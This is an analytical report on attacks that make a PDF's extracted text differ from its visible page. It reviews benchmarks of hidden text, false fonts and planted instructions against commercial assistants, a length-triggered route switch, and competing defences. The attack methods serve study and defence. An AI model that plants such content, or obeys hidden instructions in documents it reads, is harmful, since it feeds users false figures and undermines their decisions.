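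Such errors also occur without an attacker. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* describes a PDF in which the extracted text had the capitals V, I and X in lowercase in about 175 cases, so that COVID-19 became COvID-19. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, traced the fault to the file's ToUnicode data by copying text from the PDF and repeating the extraction with MuPDF, which made the same errors. The page images were correct, and OCR and multimodal models read them correctly. A wrong capital is harmless, but attackers use the same mechanism, and the same fault in a table of digits would do harm.

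Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) tested that mechanism on its own in *Exploiting PDF Obfuscation in LLMs, arXiv, and More*, a February preprint. They used false fonts against language models on six platforms, much as *PDF Mirage* had used them against search engines and a plagiarism detector. Most systems that relied on text extraction returned the wrong text, whereas systems based on OCR were robust.

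That contrast is useful because the Split-View tests do not provide it. Extracted text affected the answers of all seven APIs tested, so the tests cannot show how a service performs when it works from page images alone. But Luo and colleagues tried only one family of mismatch, false fonts, to which OCR is immune almost by definition. Their result is good evidence about the processing route, but much weaker evidence about other ways of misleading a model that reads images.

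Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the processing route affects whether hidden content reaches the model. Separate teams, using different files, both found that text extraction let false content through on most of the systems that used it. Liu and Ming's study is better documented. It has passed peer review for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and other researchers can rerun it with the published files.

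### Limits of the benchmark

All the test documents are synthetic and one page long. A false paragraph makes up a large part of a one-page document, but it might not appear in the summary of a 40-page report. Liu and Ming also inserted the 14 mechanisms that can carry text of the attacker's choice into an existing PDF, without changing how its first page looked. In each case, at least one of the six converters recovered the false text. This shows that the mechanisms don't depend on synthetic files, but the researchers did not report testing the modified PDFs on the commercial services.

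The question-answering prompt is a further weakness because it requires the model to return only the short answer. A model that detected a conflict between the text and the image could not report it without breaking that instruction. The task therefore measures which version the model bases its answer on, and probably understates how often a model would warn a user who asked more naturally.

The false content was also harmless and contained no instructions, so the results don't show whether a model would follow hidden ones. Some evidence on this comes from studies that Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite, in which hidden instructions changed the scores language models gave when reviewing academic papers.

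The benchmark also can't show how often people encounter such files. One indication comes from a study of 196,682 résumés from May 2026, mentioned in Search Engine Journal's trade-press article *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. Roughly 1 per cent, or nearly 2,000, contained hidden prompt injections. Job applicants have an unusually strong motive to influence an automated reader, so the rate among ordinary business documents is probably lower.

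### Measurements since March 2026

Providers have since released newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4. These might ignore false text more reliably, but they might also receive the same text from unchanged ingestion software. Liu and Ming's extra tests point towards the second possibility, because Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the same count as Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.5's count was only three lower than GPT-5.4's.

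Two tests from November 2026 suggest that the problem persists. The larger is Li's study of Office documents, which tested five attacks, none containing an instruction. Each of the eight assistants and coding agents was misled by at least one attack, and Gemini was misled by all five. Li counted an attack as successful only if the answer adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy. The most reliable attack involved no hidden content and instead used a spreadsheet's number format to make the displayed value differ from the stored one. It misled all four chat assistants and three of the four coding agents in at least nine trials out of ten.

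Li also examined ten extractors and found 31 places in Office files where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 the extractor returned something invisible, and in 12 it dropped something visible. The Split-View tests focus on false additions and substitutions, so they would largely miss these omissions. If an assistant never receives a visible exception in a contract, it can mislead its user as badly as if it had received an invented clause.

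The other test, in Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (2026), used a PDF. Howard gave Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an algebra quiz with five visible problems and a sixth that existed only in the extracted text. Both solved the sixth problem, but not when given a clean version of the quiz. Both also remarked that the problem was not on the visible page. Most models in the Split-View tests made no comparable remark, but Howard had asked for a full answer sheet, which left room for comments. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version, so the test can't show how often this happens, but it does show that hidden content still reached two current assistants through an ordinary upload.

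No provider has announced a general fix in response to the Split-View results. Liu and Ming reported the results to all seven companies before submitting the paper, and describe the discussions as ongoing. A related case suggests that some companies may not consider such attacks their responsibility. In *Poisoned Typeface*, Paz reports that researchers at the security company LayerX used a custom font to make a web page display dangerous instructions while its underlying text was harmless. All eleven assistants they tested in December 2025 without full browser rendering called the page safe. LayerX informed the affected companies, and all except Microsoft replied that the attack was out of scope because it involved social engineering (deceiving a person into doing the harm).

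## Four proposals for where to put the defence

Researchers and companies disagree about which step between the PDF and the answer should stop a view mismatch. Some want the assistant to read only the rendered page. Others want software to inspect the file before extracting the text. A third group wants software to compare the extracted text with the rendered page. A fourth expects hostile text to reach the model whatever the ingestion software does, and focuses on limiting the damage.

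### What a defence should secure

Liu and Ming's conditions of soundness and completeness give these proposals a common standard. Extraction is sound if it doesn't add or contradict anything material, and complete if it doesn't lose anything the user's task depends on.

Take an invoice whose page shows the supplier's name, a due date and a total of £1,480. Its extracted text could go wrong in three ways:

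| Extracted text | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the total as £4,180 | No, it contradicts the page | No, £1,480 is missing |
| Gives £1,480, then a hidden line with a "revised total" of £4,180 | No, it adds a claim | Yes |
| Gives no total, because that part of the page is a picture | Yes | No |

None of these errors matters if the user asks only who sent the invoice. But services often extract the text before the user asks a question, so the ingestion software has to preserve every claim the user might later ask about.

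Liu and Ming apply the same two conditions to the model's answer. The answer can be sound even when the extraction is not, for instance if the model also has the page image and detects that it conflicts with the extracted text. A defence can therefore act on the model's input or on what the model does with it. In both cases, Liu and Ming assume an attacker who controls the PDF but not the user's request or the service's software.

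### Read only the rendered page

Luo and colleagues argue for rendering the page and reading the image with computer vision, because an attacker can make the extracted text differ arbitrarily from the page using only features that the PDF standard allows. Developers have no bug to fix, since an extractor that follows the standard perfectly can still return £4,180.

Software that works from the page image needs no list of known attacks, and a newly discovered mechanism does not affect it as long as the page looks the same. For the invoice, £4,180 would not reach the model in the first two cases, and the total in the third would become readable. Liu and Ming favour comparing the two views in the long run, but they too call rendering the strongest defence against this class of attack if the service applies it consistently.

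Luo and colleagues recommend reading pages as images for security-sensitive uses. They call it "one better approach", which leaves room for text extraction in other uses, and that seems reasonable. A library that indexes a million old reports for search would pay a lot to have every page read as an image, and a few hidden words would do it little harm. A company that pays invoices based on an assistant's answers could lose much more from one wrong total.

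The main objection is that recognition makes mistakes. If the model reads £1,480 as £1,430, the result is wrong even without an attacker. This approach also discards stored text that has a legitimate purpose, such as the replacement text for a decorative initial. Images can carry attacks too. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* warns that attackers could hide instructions in images that accompany harmless text.

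### Inspect the file before extracting its text

Thienpreecha and Subramanian observe that hidden text is often suspicious because of how it reached the model, regardless of what it says. For example, a sentence asking reviewers to be generous is normal in a conference's printed guidelines but is a sign of manipulation when it sits beyond the edge of a submitted paper's page. A classifier that receives only plain text cannot tell these cases apart, so Thienpreecha and Subramanian propose inspecting the PDF before its text is extracted.

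Their detector counts features in the page's drawing commands, such as off-page text, white text, tiny fonts and text the viewer does not paint. It also measures how the text is spread over the page. It combines these numbers with features of the extracted words to classify the whole file as benign or injected.

OpenDataLoader, an open-source converter, removes suspicious text and converts the rest of the file. Of the 16 PDF tools that Liu and Ming tested, it was the only publicly available extractor that advertised built-in filters against prompt injection. PyPI's *LlamaIndex reader for OpenDataLoader PDF* lists four filters that a developer can switch off: hidden text, off-page text, tiny text and text on hidden layers.

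Julia makes the project's case for this design in *Stopping Hidden Threats*. The filters run before any text reaches the model, and they are on by default, so many developers who have never heard of hidden text will get some protection. Julia's examples include CV screening and academic review, where an automated system may process a file before anyone looks at it. LangChain's *OpenDataLoader PDF* describes a rule-based converter that runs entirely on the user's machine and handles large collections quickly. The model still gets exact characters.

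However, Julia's claim that downstream agents "see only what real readers would" is too strong. All four filters look for hidden content, so they could miss a false character table that causes a visible £1,480 to be extracted as £4,180. The description in LangChain's documentation is more careful, saying only that likely injections are filtered and the risk is reduced. Thienpreecha and Subramanian designed their detector to find hidden instructions, so it could also miss a wrong total.

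Luo's *All Our TeX Source Are Not Belong to You* (2026) raises a more general objection. The blog post examines how the preprint server arXiv tries to recognise PDFs made with TeX. Luo found that the server looked for telltale words in the file's metadata and font names, and that a short script could remove them. He argues that if someone can rewrite a structural feature without changing the rendered page, that feature is a convention and not reliable evidence of where the file came from.

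The argument only partly applies to hidden text. A TeX document doesn't need its telltale font name, whereas a hidden sentence needs something in the file that makes it invisible on the page while leaving it available to an extractor. But the attacker can do this in many ways, and the inspection has to detect the one used.

Liu and Ming also built a scanner that inspects the file's structure, but they use it only to select files for a closer comparison between page and text. They advise against blocking a PDF on the scanner's findings alone.

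### Compare the page with the text

Liu and Ming think the service should enforce what they call a boundary contract between the meaning a person can see and the text the model receives. They argue that repairing individual extractors is not enough because a new extractor can comply with the PDF standard and still reintroduce the same ambiguity. The contract allows the page and the text to differ, but the service decides which differences are legitimate and blocks any change it has not checked.

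Murray's PhantomLint, the tool that renders a page and runs OCR on it, makes a narrower comparison:

1. It divides the document's text into blocks and searches each block for passages that resemble instructions to a model.
2. For each suspicious block, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies.
3. It renders that area and runs OCR on the image.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result.
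5. It reports a suspicious passage if it overlaps with the listed words.

The area has to be small because the same words may be visible elsewhere on the page. Text beyond the page edge has no visible area, so OCR returns nothing and the whole passage counts as hidden.

Murray argues that a defence should not depend on knowing how text is hidden, because attackers have a motive to keep inventing new ways to hide it. His test checks only whether the words are visible. It can use any existing detector for the first step, and it saves time by running OCR only where that detector has found something. Murray also wants few false alarms, since people stop using a tool that raises too many.

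PhantomLint's first step leaves the invoice unprotected, because a false total doesn't resemble an instruction and so would not be compared with the page. Without that step, the total would be compared, but every block would need OCR, and every misread word could raise an alarm. The fourth step checks only for additions, so it would miss a visible total that extraction had lost. It also ignores word order, so a scrambled table would pass. These choices are sensible for finding hidden prompts, but they provide only part of what Liu and Ming mean by soundness and none of what they mean by completeness.

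Liu and Ming's own proposal covers all of these cases, but they present it as a longer-term direction, not a finished tool. The hard part is deciding which differences are legitimate. The service has to accept a ligature that becomes two letters, and the OCR text of a scan if it matches the image. But a rule that allows one wrong character in ten, to accommodate OCR errors, would also allow a changed digit in a payment amount. The service therefore has to compare claims, as the definitions do, which is much harder than comparing strings.

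A service that has already rendered and read every page could discard the extracted text and answer from the image. If it compares the two instead, recognition errors and false extracted text both show up as disagreements, and the user can learn that a file may have been doctored. But someone has to settle each disagreement.

LayerX, the security company behind the custom-font test on web pages, recommends much the same comparison for browsers. An assistant would extract the page's text, render the page with its fonts, and check whether the two differ significantly. LayerX also recommends a fallback that takes almost no effort: an assistant that cannot make this comparison should avoid strong claims, such as that a page is safe.

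### Assume that hostile text will get in

None of the defences described so far stops an instruction printed in full view. The extracted text matches the page exactly, and the model may still obey the instruction. Supporters of the fourth proposal therefore see hidden text in PDFs as one case of a larger problem that better converters will not solve.

OpenAI makes this point about agents that use a web browser, which may encounter untrusted instructions in emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and any web page. A perfect PDF converter would protect only against instructions that arrive in PDFs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than crude commands to override the model's instructions. A filter that looks for malicious strings is poorly suited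 to catching a message that reads like a plausible request from a colleague.

OWASP doubts that attacks can be prevented completely, because language models are partly random. Its guidance therefore combines measures that make an attack less likely to succeed with measures that limit the harm if it does. The list reproduced in *OWASP LLM01:2025* includes marking external content as untrusted, checking the format of the model's output with ordinary code, and giving the application only the access it needs. SC Media explains that a model with narrow permissions may be tricked into requesting something it shouldn't have, but it cannot carry out the request. OWASP also recommends that a person approve high-risk actions.

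AI laboratories also train their models to resist attacks. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI uses language models as automated attackers against its browser agent. When they find a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains updated models to resist it and uses records of the attack to improve the monitoring around those models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI considers deterministic guarantees "challenging" and expects the work to take years.

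Training a model to ignore embedded instructions doesn't help with the invoice, because £4,180 is a false statement, not an instruction. Limited permissions could help. If the assistant can prepare a payment but not send it, a person has to approve the amount. They will catch the error if they check the amount against the page, but not if they check it against the assistant's summary, which will also contain £4,180.

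It is also hard to tell in advance which permissions are harmless. OpenAI's example is an agent that loads an image or previews a link in the background. The address it requests can contain private data, so the data can leak even if the agent's visible answer contains none of it. Restricting the agent to trusted websites helps only partly, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses.

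A service could adopt all four approaches, and OpenAI describes its safeguards as layered. But the approaches draw on the same budget and engineering time, so a company that believes models can learn to resist hostile text has less reason to pay for rendering every page.

### Whose responsibility it is

Liu and Ming propose that the service that accepts the file should enforce the contract. They don't blame any one company or component for the failures they found, or treat the companies' replies to their reports as confirmation of harm.

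Some companies stated a position on a related problem when LayerX sent them its web-font findings in December 2025. That mismatch ran in the opposite direction from most hidden-text attacks. The extraction was incomplete, because it lost the visible instructions that mattered most to the question of whether the page was safe. LayerX published these responses:

| Company | Response, as LayerX reports it |
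|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted the report and opened a case; LayerX says it fully addressed the issue |
| Google | Accepted the report as high priority, then closed it in January 2026 because the scenario relied too much on social engineering |
| Anthropic | Out of scope, as social engineering and as a content issue with prompts and responses |
| OpenAI | Out of scope, and without the impact required for further review |
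| Perplexity | A known limitation of language models, not a security vulnerability |
| xAI | Out of scope for this programme, which directs model issues to another address |
| Dia, an AI browser | Out of scope unless an injection automatically steals sensitive data or takes unauthorised actions |

The replies in the table vary more than LayerX's summary, which says that all the companies except Microsoft dismissed the attack as social engineering. Only Google, Anthropic and Perplexity mention social engineering in the replies LayerX quotes, and Google treated the report as serious for six weeks. "Out of scope" here means only that a problem falls outside the rules of a company's programme for reporting security flaws, and the company can still work on it elsewhere. LayerX sells security products and chose which passages to quote, so its account of the companies' indifference warrants some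 caution.

None of the replies concerned PDFs, and some of the reasoning would not apply to them. Perplexity argued that the user had to run the dangerous commands personally, but a false invoice total goes straight into the answer without the user doing anything further. Dia's rule, however, explicitly excludes prompt injections that lead only to misinformation, so a company with the same rule would probably also reject a report about a false total.

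### Where the proposals depend on facts

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions that tests can help to answer.

- Do processing routes stay fixed? Reading only the rendered page protects users if the service does it for every file. If length or a setting can bring extracted text back, users cannot rely on the protection without knowing when that happens.
- Is the rendered page safe to read? Luo and colleagues' proposal assumes that models read images accurately and that attackers gain little by putting their content into the picture. A comparison between page and text needs accurate reading as well, or it will produce false alarms.
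- Can checks on the file find mismatches without rejecting ordinary documents? The case for keeping cheap extraction depends on this, including for kinds of manipulation that the developers of the check did not anticipate.
- Do models resist hostile text once they have it? If they do so reliably, hidden instructions matter less and the ingestion software can be less strict about them. False facts would remain a problem, unless models also learn to notice when the text and the page disagree.

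## Whether page limits and routing protect users

Of the commercial routes Liu and Ming tested, only Gemini's web chat resisted every attack. Its exposure count on their one-page files was 0 out of 25, compared with 12 for Gemini 3 through the API. It would explain this if the web chat used only page images, since the false text doesn't appear in them. But page images cost more as a file gets longer, so the researchers checked whether longer files get the same protection.

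### The page-count experiment

Liu and Ming padded each test document with harmless filler pages and kept the page with the view mismatch at the end. The table shows how many mechanisms in each family succeeded.

| Pages | Overridden text | Hidden content | Changed reading order | Font decoding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 40 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
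| 80 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

The chat displayed no notice that it was processing the file differently at 120 pages. Someone who had found it reliable on short files would have had no reason to trust it less on a long one.

At 120 pages, extracted text must have reached the model, because the rendered pages don't contain the false claims. For the shorter files, the absence of errors only suggests that the model worked from images. A very good filter could have the same effect, but this is less likely because it would have to handle all four families, and even the best of the 16 extraction tools failed on nine mechanisms.

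On long files, the chat also did much worse than Gemini's API did on one-page files. Six font-decoding mechanisms worked in the chat at 120 pages, while at most two can have worked through the API. The chat's long-file route therefore probably uses a different extractor from the API. The chat's totals by family match those of GPT-5.4's API, but four matching totals are far too little evidence to show that the two share software.

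### What the experiment leaves open

The switch could happen at any length from 81 to 120 pages. If it depends only on the number of pages, there are 40 possible thresholds, and an auditor who halves the range with each upload would need at most

$$\lceil \log_2 40 \rceil = 6$$

more uploads to find the right one.

But the limit may be on text tokens or megabytes rather than pages, since filler pages also add text and make the file larger. An auditor could distinguish these by testing a PDF with 120 nearly blank pages, one with 60 very dense pages, and a short one with a huge photograph. A limit on image tokens would be harder to distinguish from a page limit, because every page image uses the same number of tokens at a given setting, at least in Google's API. The threshold may also vary by subscription, because paying subscribers get a larger context window, according to Google's *Upload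 & analyze files in Gemini Apps*.

The effect of the test page's position is also unknown. Liu and Ming always put it last, so their results fit two rules. The service may switch the whole file to extracted text once it is too long, or it may read the first 80 or more pages as images and use extracted text only for the rest. Under the second rule, a false claim on page 5 of a 120-page file would still fail. Testing the same page at the start, middle and end would show which rule the service follows.

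*IntraGuard* (2026), a paper about reviewers who hand their work to chatbots, describes a common text-based design that cuts off the end of an overlong document. Gemini's chat can't have cut off the end of the 120-page PDF, because the false text on the last page still reached the model.

It is also unclear whether the behaviour persists, because Google has released new models since Gemini 3 and can change the chat's ingestion software at any time. The experiment still shows that a clean result on short files is not evidence about long ones.

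### Refusing, switching and selecting

Services deal with overlong files in three main ways, and the security consequences differ a lot.

A service can refuse a long PDF. Anthropic sets page limits for the Claude API and warns that requests with large PDFs can fail even below those limits. Claude's chat product also refuses PDFs of more than 1,000 pages and displays an error message that the file is too large.

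It can instead accept the file and switch to another route, as Gemini's chat appears to do. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude's chat also switches, processing only the text of PDFs over 100 pages. Anthropic documents this, but users have to find the help article. Google lists limits on the size and number of files for Gemini's chat but no change of route. It describes a warning that uploads "may be too large for the best results" and explains that the answer could miss connections or details. A user who saw that warning would expect a less thorough answer but would not suspect that it came from text they can't see.

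A service can also give the model selected passages. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes how the company's product for large organisations does this. If a document has more than 110,000 tokens of text, the first 110,000 go into the model's context window and the rest is available only through search. These numbers may be out of date, because the article also covers OpenAI's older o-series models and includes a warning that the details may change without notice.

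With several files, the selection also depends on what else the user uploads. The software divides 55,000 tokens evenly among the documents, then allocates another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. A report of 100,000 tokens fits completely if the user uploads it alone. If the user adds a second report of the same length, each gets

$$\frac{55{,}000}{2} + \frac{55{,}000}{2} = 55{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

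and the other 45,000 tokens of each are available only through the search. By OpenAI's estimate that 128,000 tokens hold about 200 pages, that is roughly 70 pages per report.

Selecting only parts of a document does not reliably protect users against hidden content. A false sentence near the start of a single long document is always included if the extractor returns it, and one near the end is included if the search finds it. The model may also never receive a visible exception on page 190. OpenAI says its GPT models run only one search per prompt, so the search can easily miss a clause when a question covers several. In Liu and Ming's terms, the input can be both unsound and incomplete.

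### The sender chooses the length

A switch that depends on page count gives control of the route to whoever made the file. To see why this matters, let $E(\ell)$ be the set of mechanisms that work on a file of $\ell$ pages, and $p(\ell)$ the share of uploads with that length. For accidental view mismatches, a reasonable measure of exposure is the average,

$$\sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,|E(\ell)|.$$

Suppose 95 per cent of uploads are short enough for page images and the rest take the route that Gemini's chat used at 120 pages. (The 95 per cent is an invented figure.) The average is then $0.05 \times 21 \approx 1$ mechanism, which is excellent. An attacker, however, isn't a random draw from the uploads. The attacker picks $\ell$, so the relevant number is

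$$\max_{\ell} |E(\ell)| = 21.$$

Keeping the threshold secret would not help much, because the attacker only has to exceed it.

Length constrains some attackers, because a company could reject a 120-page invoice or CV as absurdly long. But contracts with their schedules, annual reports, tender documents and theses are often that long without padding. People are also less likely to read such documents in full, so human checking is weakest for the same documents that lose the technical check because of the switch.

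If a service refuses files too long to process as page images, an attacker can't change the processing route by sending a longer file, because the user gets no answer at all. The user loses some time, which is much better than acting on a false payment date. But refusing long files doesn't make the accepted ones any safer. The Claude API has a page limit, and Sonnet 4.6 still had an exposure count of 15 on one-page files.

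When one program rejects a PDF, the program that sent it may also switch to another processing route. Extend, a document-processing company, describes such a fallback in an account of its own benchmark. When a model provider rejects a PDF because of its size or page count, Extend's software renders the pages and sends them as images. If there are still too many, it sends smaller groups of pages and merges the results. Extend's fallback uses rendered pages, but another developer could just as easily fall back to a text extractor, and the end user would never see the original refusal. Users can also undo the protection themselves if the chat rejects a file and they copy its text from a PDF viewer into the message box, because the assistant then receives extracted text.

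### The same model through other routes

Factors other than page count also change the route. Liu and Ming repeated their one-page tests in each company's web chat, again counting a mechanism if it succeeded at least once.

| Model | Exposure count, API | Exposure count, web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Qwen | 17 each | 14 and 13 |
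| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |

The Qwen results are the least comparable, because the API test used Qwen-Long and the chat test used Qwen 3.5. Without Gemini, the average is 16.8 through the APIs and 16.2 in web chat, so web chat is not generally safer.

Claude's count rose by four in the chat, even though Anthropic's help article said Claude analyses both text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages. If the article was accurate when Liu and Ming ran the test, the model had a correct image of each one-page file and still repeated the false text for 19 mechanisms. This supports the earlier finding that images give little protection when the model also receives extracted text.

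How ChatGPT reads a PDF can also depend on the user's subscription and where the file is stored. According to OpenAI's *File Uploads FAQ*, only the Enterprise plan processes images inside PDFs, while the other plans extract the digital text and discard the images. OpenAI's *Visual Retrieval with PDFs FAQ* adds that Enterprise users get image processing only for files uploaded in a conversation. Files stored in a project, or as reference material for a custom version of ChatGPT, get text-only retrieval. Neither FAQ has a fixed date, so these details may have changed.

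The hosting provider can also affect exposure. GPT-5.4's exposure count fell from 21 on OpenAI's API to 17 on Microsoft's Azure. The four mechanisms that stopped working were off-page text, tiny text, text squashed to zero height, and one change of reading order. Most of these involve text in an impossible position or size, which suggests that Azure's ingestion software removes or corrects such text. Overridden text and font-decoding faults mostly still worked on Azure.

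With Sonnet 4.6, 15 mechanisms worked on Anthropic's API and 15 on Amazon's Bedrock, but they may not have been the same ones. These totals also provide little evidence about Bedrock's other settings, such as citations, which Anthropic says are necessary for page images in the Converse interface.

Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ considerably in capability, but the same 15 mechanisms worked on all three. If noticing false text depended mainly on intelligence, Opus should have done better than Haiku. The simpler explanation is that the three models share ingestion software.

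OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were each vulnerable to 21 mechanisms for hiding text, and GPT-5.5 to 18. The three that stopped working were off-page text, tiny text and text squashed to zero height, which Azure had also blocked. Liu and Ming attribute the change to the ingestion software. The models' answers alone can't rule out an improvement in the model itself, but it would be odd for such an improvement to block exactly these three mechanisms and none of the others.

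Running a model locally doesn't remove the problem either. The counts were 16 for Ollama and 17 for LM Studio, where three more mechanisms caused a timeout before the model received any usable input.

*Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) confirmed 21 mechanisms by which Excel, Word and PowerPoint files can give a model something different from what Office displays. As with PDFs, exposure depended on how the software was configured to read files as well as on the model.

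These switches differ from the page-count switch in one important respect, which is who controls them.

| What changes the route | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Page count, file type | Mostly the sender |
| Product, subscription, place of upload, other files in the upload | Mostly the user or their employer |
| Host, parser, settings | The developer of the application |
| New ingestion software | The provider or host |

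Azure's lower count is a small but real improvement for its customers, because the sender of a PDF can't move them to OpenAI's API. Gemini's chat switched routes according to the PDF's length, so a sender could remove a user's protection by making the PDF longer. If it had switched according to the user's subscription instead, a sender couldn't have done this.

### The case for routing by length

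A serious argument for routing is that it protects short files, which most people probably upload most of the time. On those files, Gemini's chat did better than any other commercial service in the tests, and its protection covered all four families, including mismatches that hide nothing. If Google had to choose one route for every length, it might decide that rendering every page costs too much and use extracted text throughout. That would leave users with a two-page letter worse off without helping users with a 120-page contract.

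This is a good argument for reading short files as images, but it doesn't justify the silent fallback. The service could keep using images for short files and either refuse long ones or accept them with a clear warning. Either option preserves the savings. A warning has almost no downside, while refusal would force people with harmless long documents to split them or go elsewhere.

For long documents, a service could also use the extracted text to find the ten most relevant pages, then give the model only the images of those pages. Hidden content could still influence which pages the search selected, but its false words would not reach the model. OpenAI describes a retrieval process for long PDFs that links passages of text to related images, but it gives the model both, so it lacks this protection. Selecting pages this way would still miss some relevant ones, and it would work poorly for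 summaries of a whole report.

### Auditing which route a service uses

An auditor who uploads a PDF with a distinctive phrase that only text extraction returns learns little if the phrase doesn't appear in the answer. The auditor can reduce this ambiguity by putting three harmless markers on the same page: one in ordinary visible text, one only in the extracted text, and one only in a picture. The ordinary marker shows whether the page reached the model. If it did, the other two narrow down which route the assistant used.

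| Extraction-only marker | Picture-only marker | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | Text and images together, or text with added OCR |
| Found | Missing | Text only |
| Missing | Found | Page images only, or filtered text with images or OCR |
| Missing | Missing | Text only, with a filter or an extractor that skips the marker |

An audit needs more than one kind of extraction-only marker. An auditor who used only tiny text would have found none of it in GPT-5.4's answers on Azure and might have concluded that the service reads page images. Liu and Ming told 16 PDF tools apart with a four-page file that avoids this problem by combining a false character table, a changed reading order and two font faults. Two tools that treat one of these alike will usually differ on another. For a security audit, which version of the page reaches the model matters more than which library produced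 it.

To catch a switch like Gemini's, the auditor has to vary the length and position as well. Four lengths, three positions and ten repetitions make

$$4 \times 3 \times 10 = 120 \text{ uploads}$$

for each product. A program can do this through an API in minutes, but it is tedious by hand in a chat window. Since most mechanisms either work nearly every time or not at all, two or three repetitions would probably be enough for a first look.

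Developers using the Gemini 3 API can confirm without a test that the model received page images, because Google's usage data counts the tokens from those images separately. The image count doesn't show whether the model also received extracted text, and Google's documentation doesn't promise a separate count for that text.

### What a dependable rule would need

A service that wants its customers to rely on page images has to use them for every file it accepts, whatever the length. A program can render a long document as images, send them to the model in groups and combine the answers, much as Extend does when a provider rejects a file. The cost grows with the number of pages, and the model may miss a connection between a definition on page 3 and a clause on page 110, but the service never has to switch to extracted text because a file is too long.

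Where the provider won't pay for that, the service should stop instead of falling back to extracted text. It should also stop when rendering fails or takes too long, since an attacker may be able to cause those conditions too. Developers who build on the service have to pass the refusal on to their users, or at least choose a fallback that is no more exposed to hidden content than the original route.

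The service should also disclose the route with each answer, not just in a general help article, because the route can differ between two files in the same conversation. For a chat user, a line such as "This answer is based on extracted text, which may differ from the pages you see" would be enough. Automated systems need the same information as a field in the API's response, so that a program that approves invoices can reject any answer based on extracted text. Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to add, but the weakest on its own, because many users will ignore the line.

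Finally, someone has to keep testing these services with files on both sides of any length limit, up to the longest file the service accepts. Gemini's chat would have received a perfect score if it had been tested only on a one-page file. The tests also need to be rerun when the ingestion software changes, which can happen without a new model name. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* recommends its own test files for this purpose with Office documents. Providers are best placed to do this because they know when they change the software, while outside auditors can only repeat their tests at intervals and may miss a change.

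## Whether the rendered page can be trusted

A service that used page images for files of any length would avoid the switch that exposed long documents in Gemini's chat. It would be a fair test of the claim by Luo and colleagues that rendering and computer vision are a better way to read PDFs when security matters. Page images block a whole class of manipulation, but they leave other risks in place and reduce accuracy somewhat.

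### What page images keep out

On a route that uses only page images, the model receives only pixels from the file, so text can reach it only by changing them. Text that the renderer doesn't draw changes no pixels, and neither does white text on a white page.

A false character table doesn't affect the rendered page, because the renderer doesn't use the table. The pixel grid doesn't record the order of the drawing commands, so the model has to infer the reading order from the layout, as a person does, and may get it wrong on a complicated page.

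This guarantees only that the content the model received was in the service's image of the page. A person may still have overlooked that content, it may be false, and the model may misread it.

### Instructions in plain view

A model that receives every page image also receives the small print on page 40 that a human reader may skip, so someone can put an instruction there without hiding it. Two studies from autumn 2026 found that models follow such instructions less often in an image than in text, though the size of the difference varies greatly between models.

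In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models two conflicting instructions, one as text and one in an image. The models followed either kind nearly every time when it appeared alone. When the two conflicted, every model followed the text instruction more often, from about twice as often on Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 300 times as often on Kimi-K2.6. The researchers attribute this to training, in which developers teach models to follow instructions given as text but mostly to describe images.

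Two experiments tested that explanation. In the first, instruction training raised the success rate of injected commands on Qwen3.5-9B from 2 to 69 per cent when the commands were given as text, but only from 0 to 5 per cent when they were given as images. In the second, training three models on harmless instructions in images raised the success rate of attacks through images by 13 to 19 percentage points. The protection is therefore a side effect of current training, and it could shrink as developers teach models to work from screenshots.

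Zhang and colleagues also tried rendering as a defence. They collected attacks from two automated methods and from seven experts who worked for 144 hours in total, then ran every attack on six models doing banking tasks. They counted a task as compromised if any attack worked.

| Model | Compromised, content as text | Compromised, content as images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
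| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Rendering changed the result greatly for Haiku but hardly at all for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The test was also easier to defend against than a PDF would be, because the attackers could only write text, which the researchers drew in plain black on white. Someone making a PDF controls the whole image. Zhang and colleagues exclude attacks that start out as images, and say their method offers no protection for scanned PDFs.

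In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026; a different team from Liu and Ming) planted different kinds of commands in 191 documents and tested six models. Rendering the documents as images made all six less likely to obey commands to add a marker to the answer or change its format. But Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its whole answer on command in 78 per cent of image trials, compared with 99 per cent of text trials.

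Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could transcribe and identify over 90 per cent of the marker and format commands in page images, but it obeyed only 38 per cent of the marker commands and 58 per cent of the format commands. Difficulty reading the commands therefore doesn't explain most of the failures.

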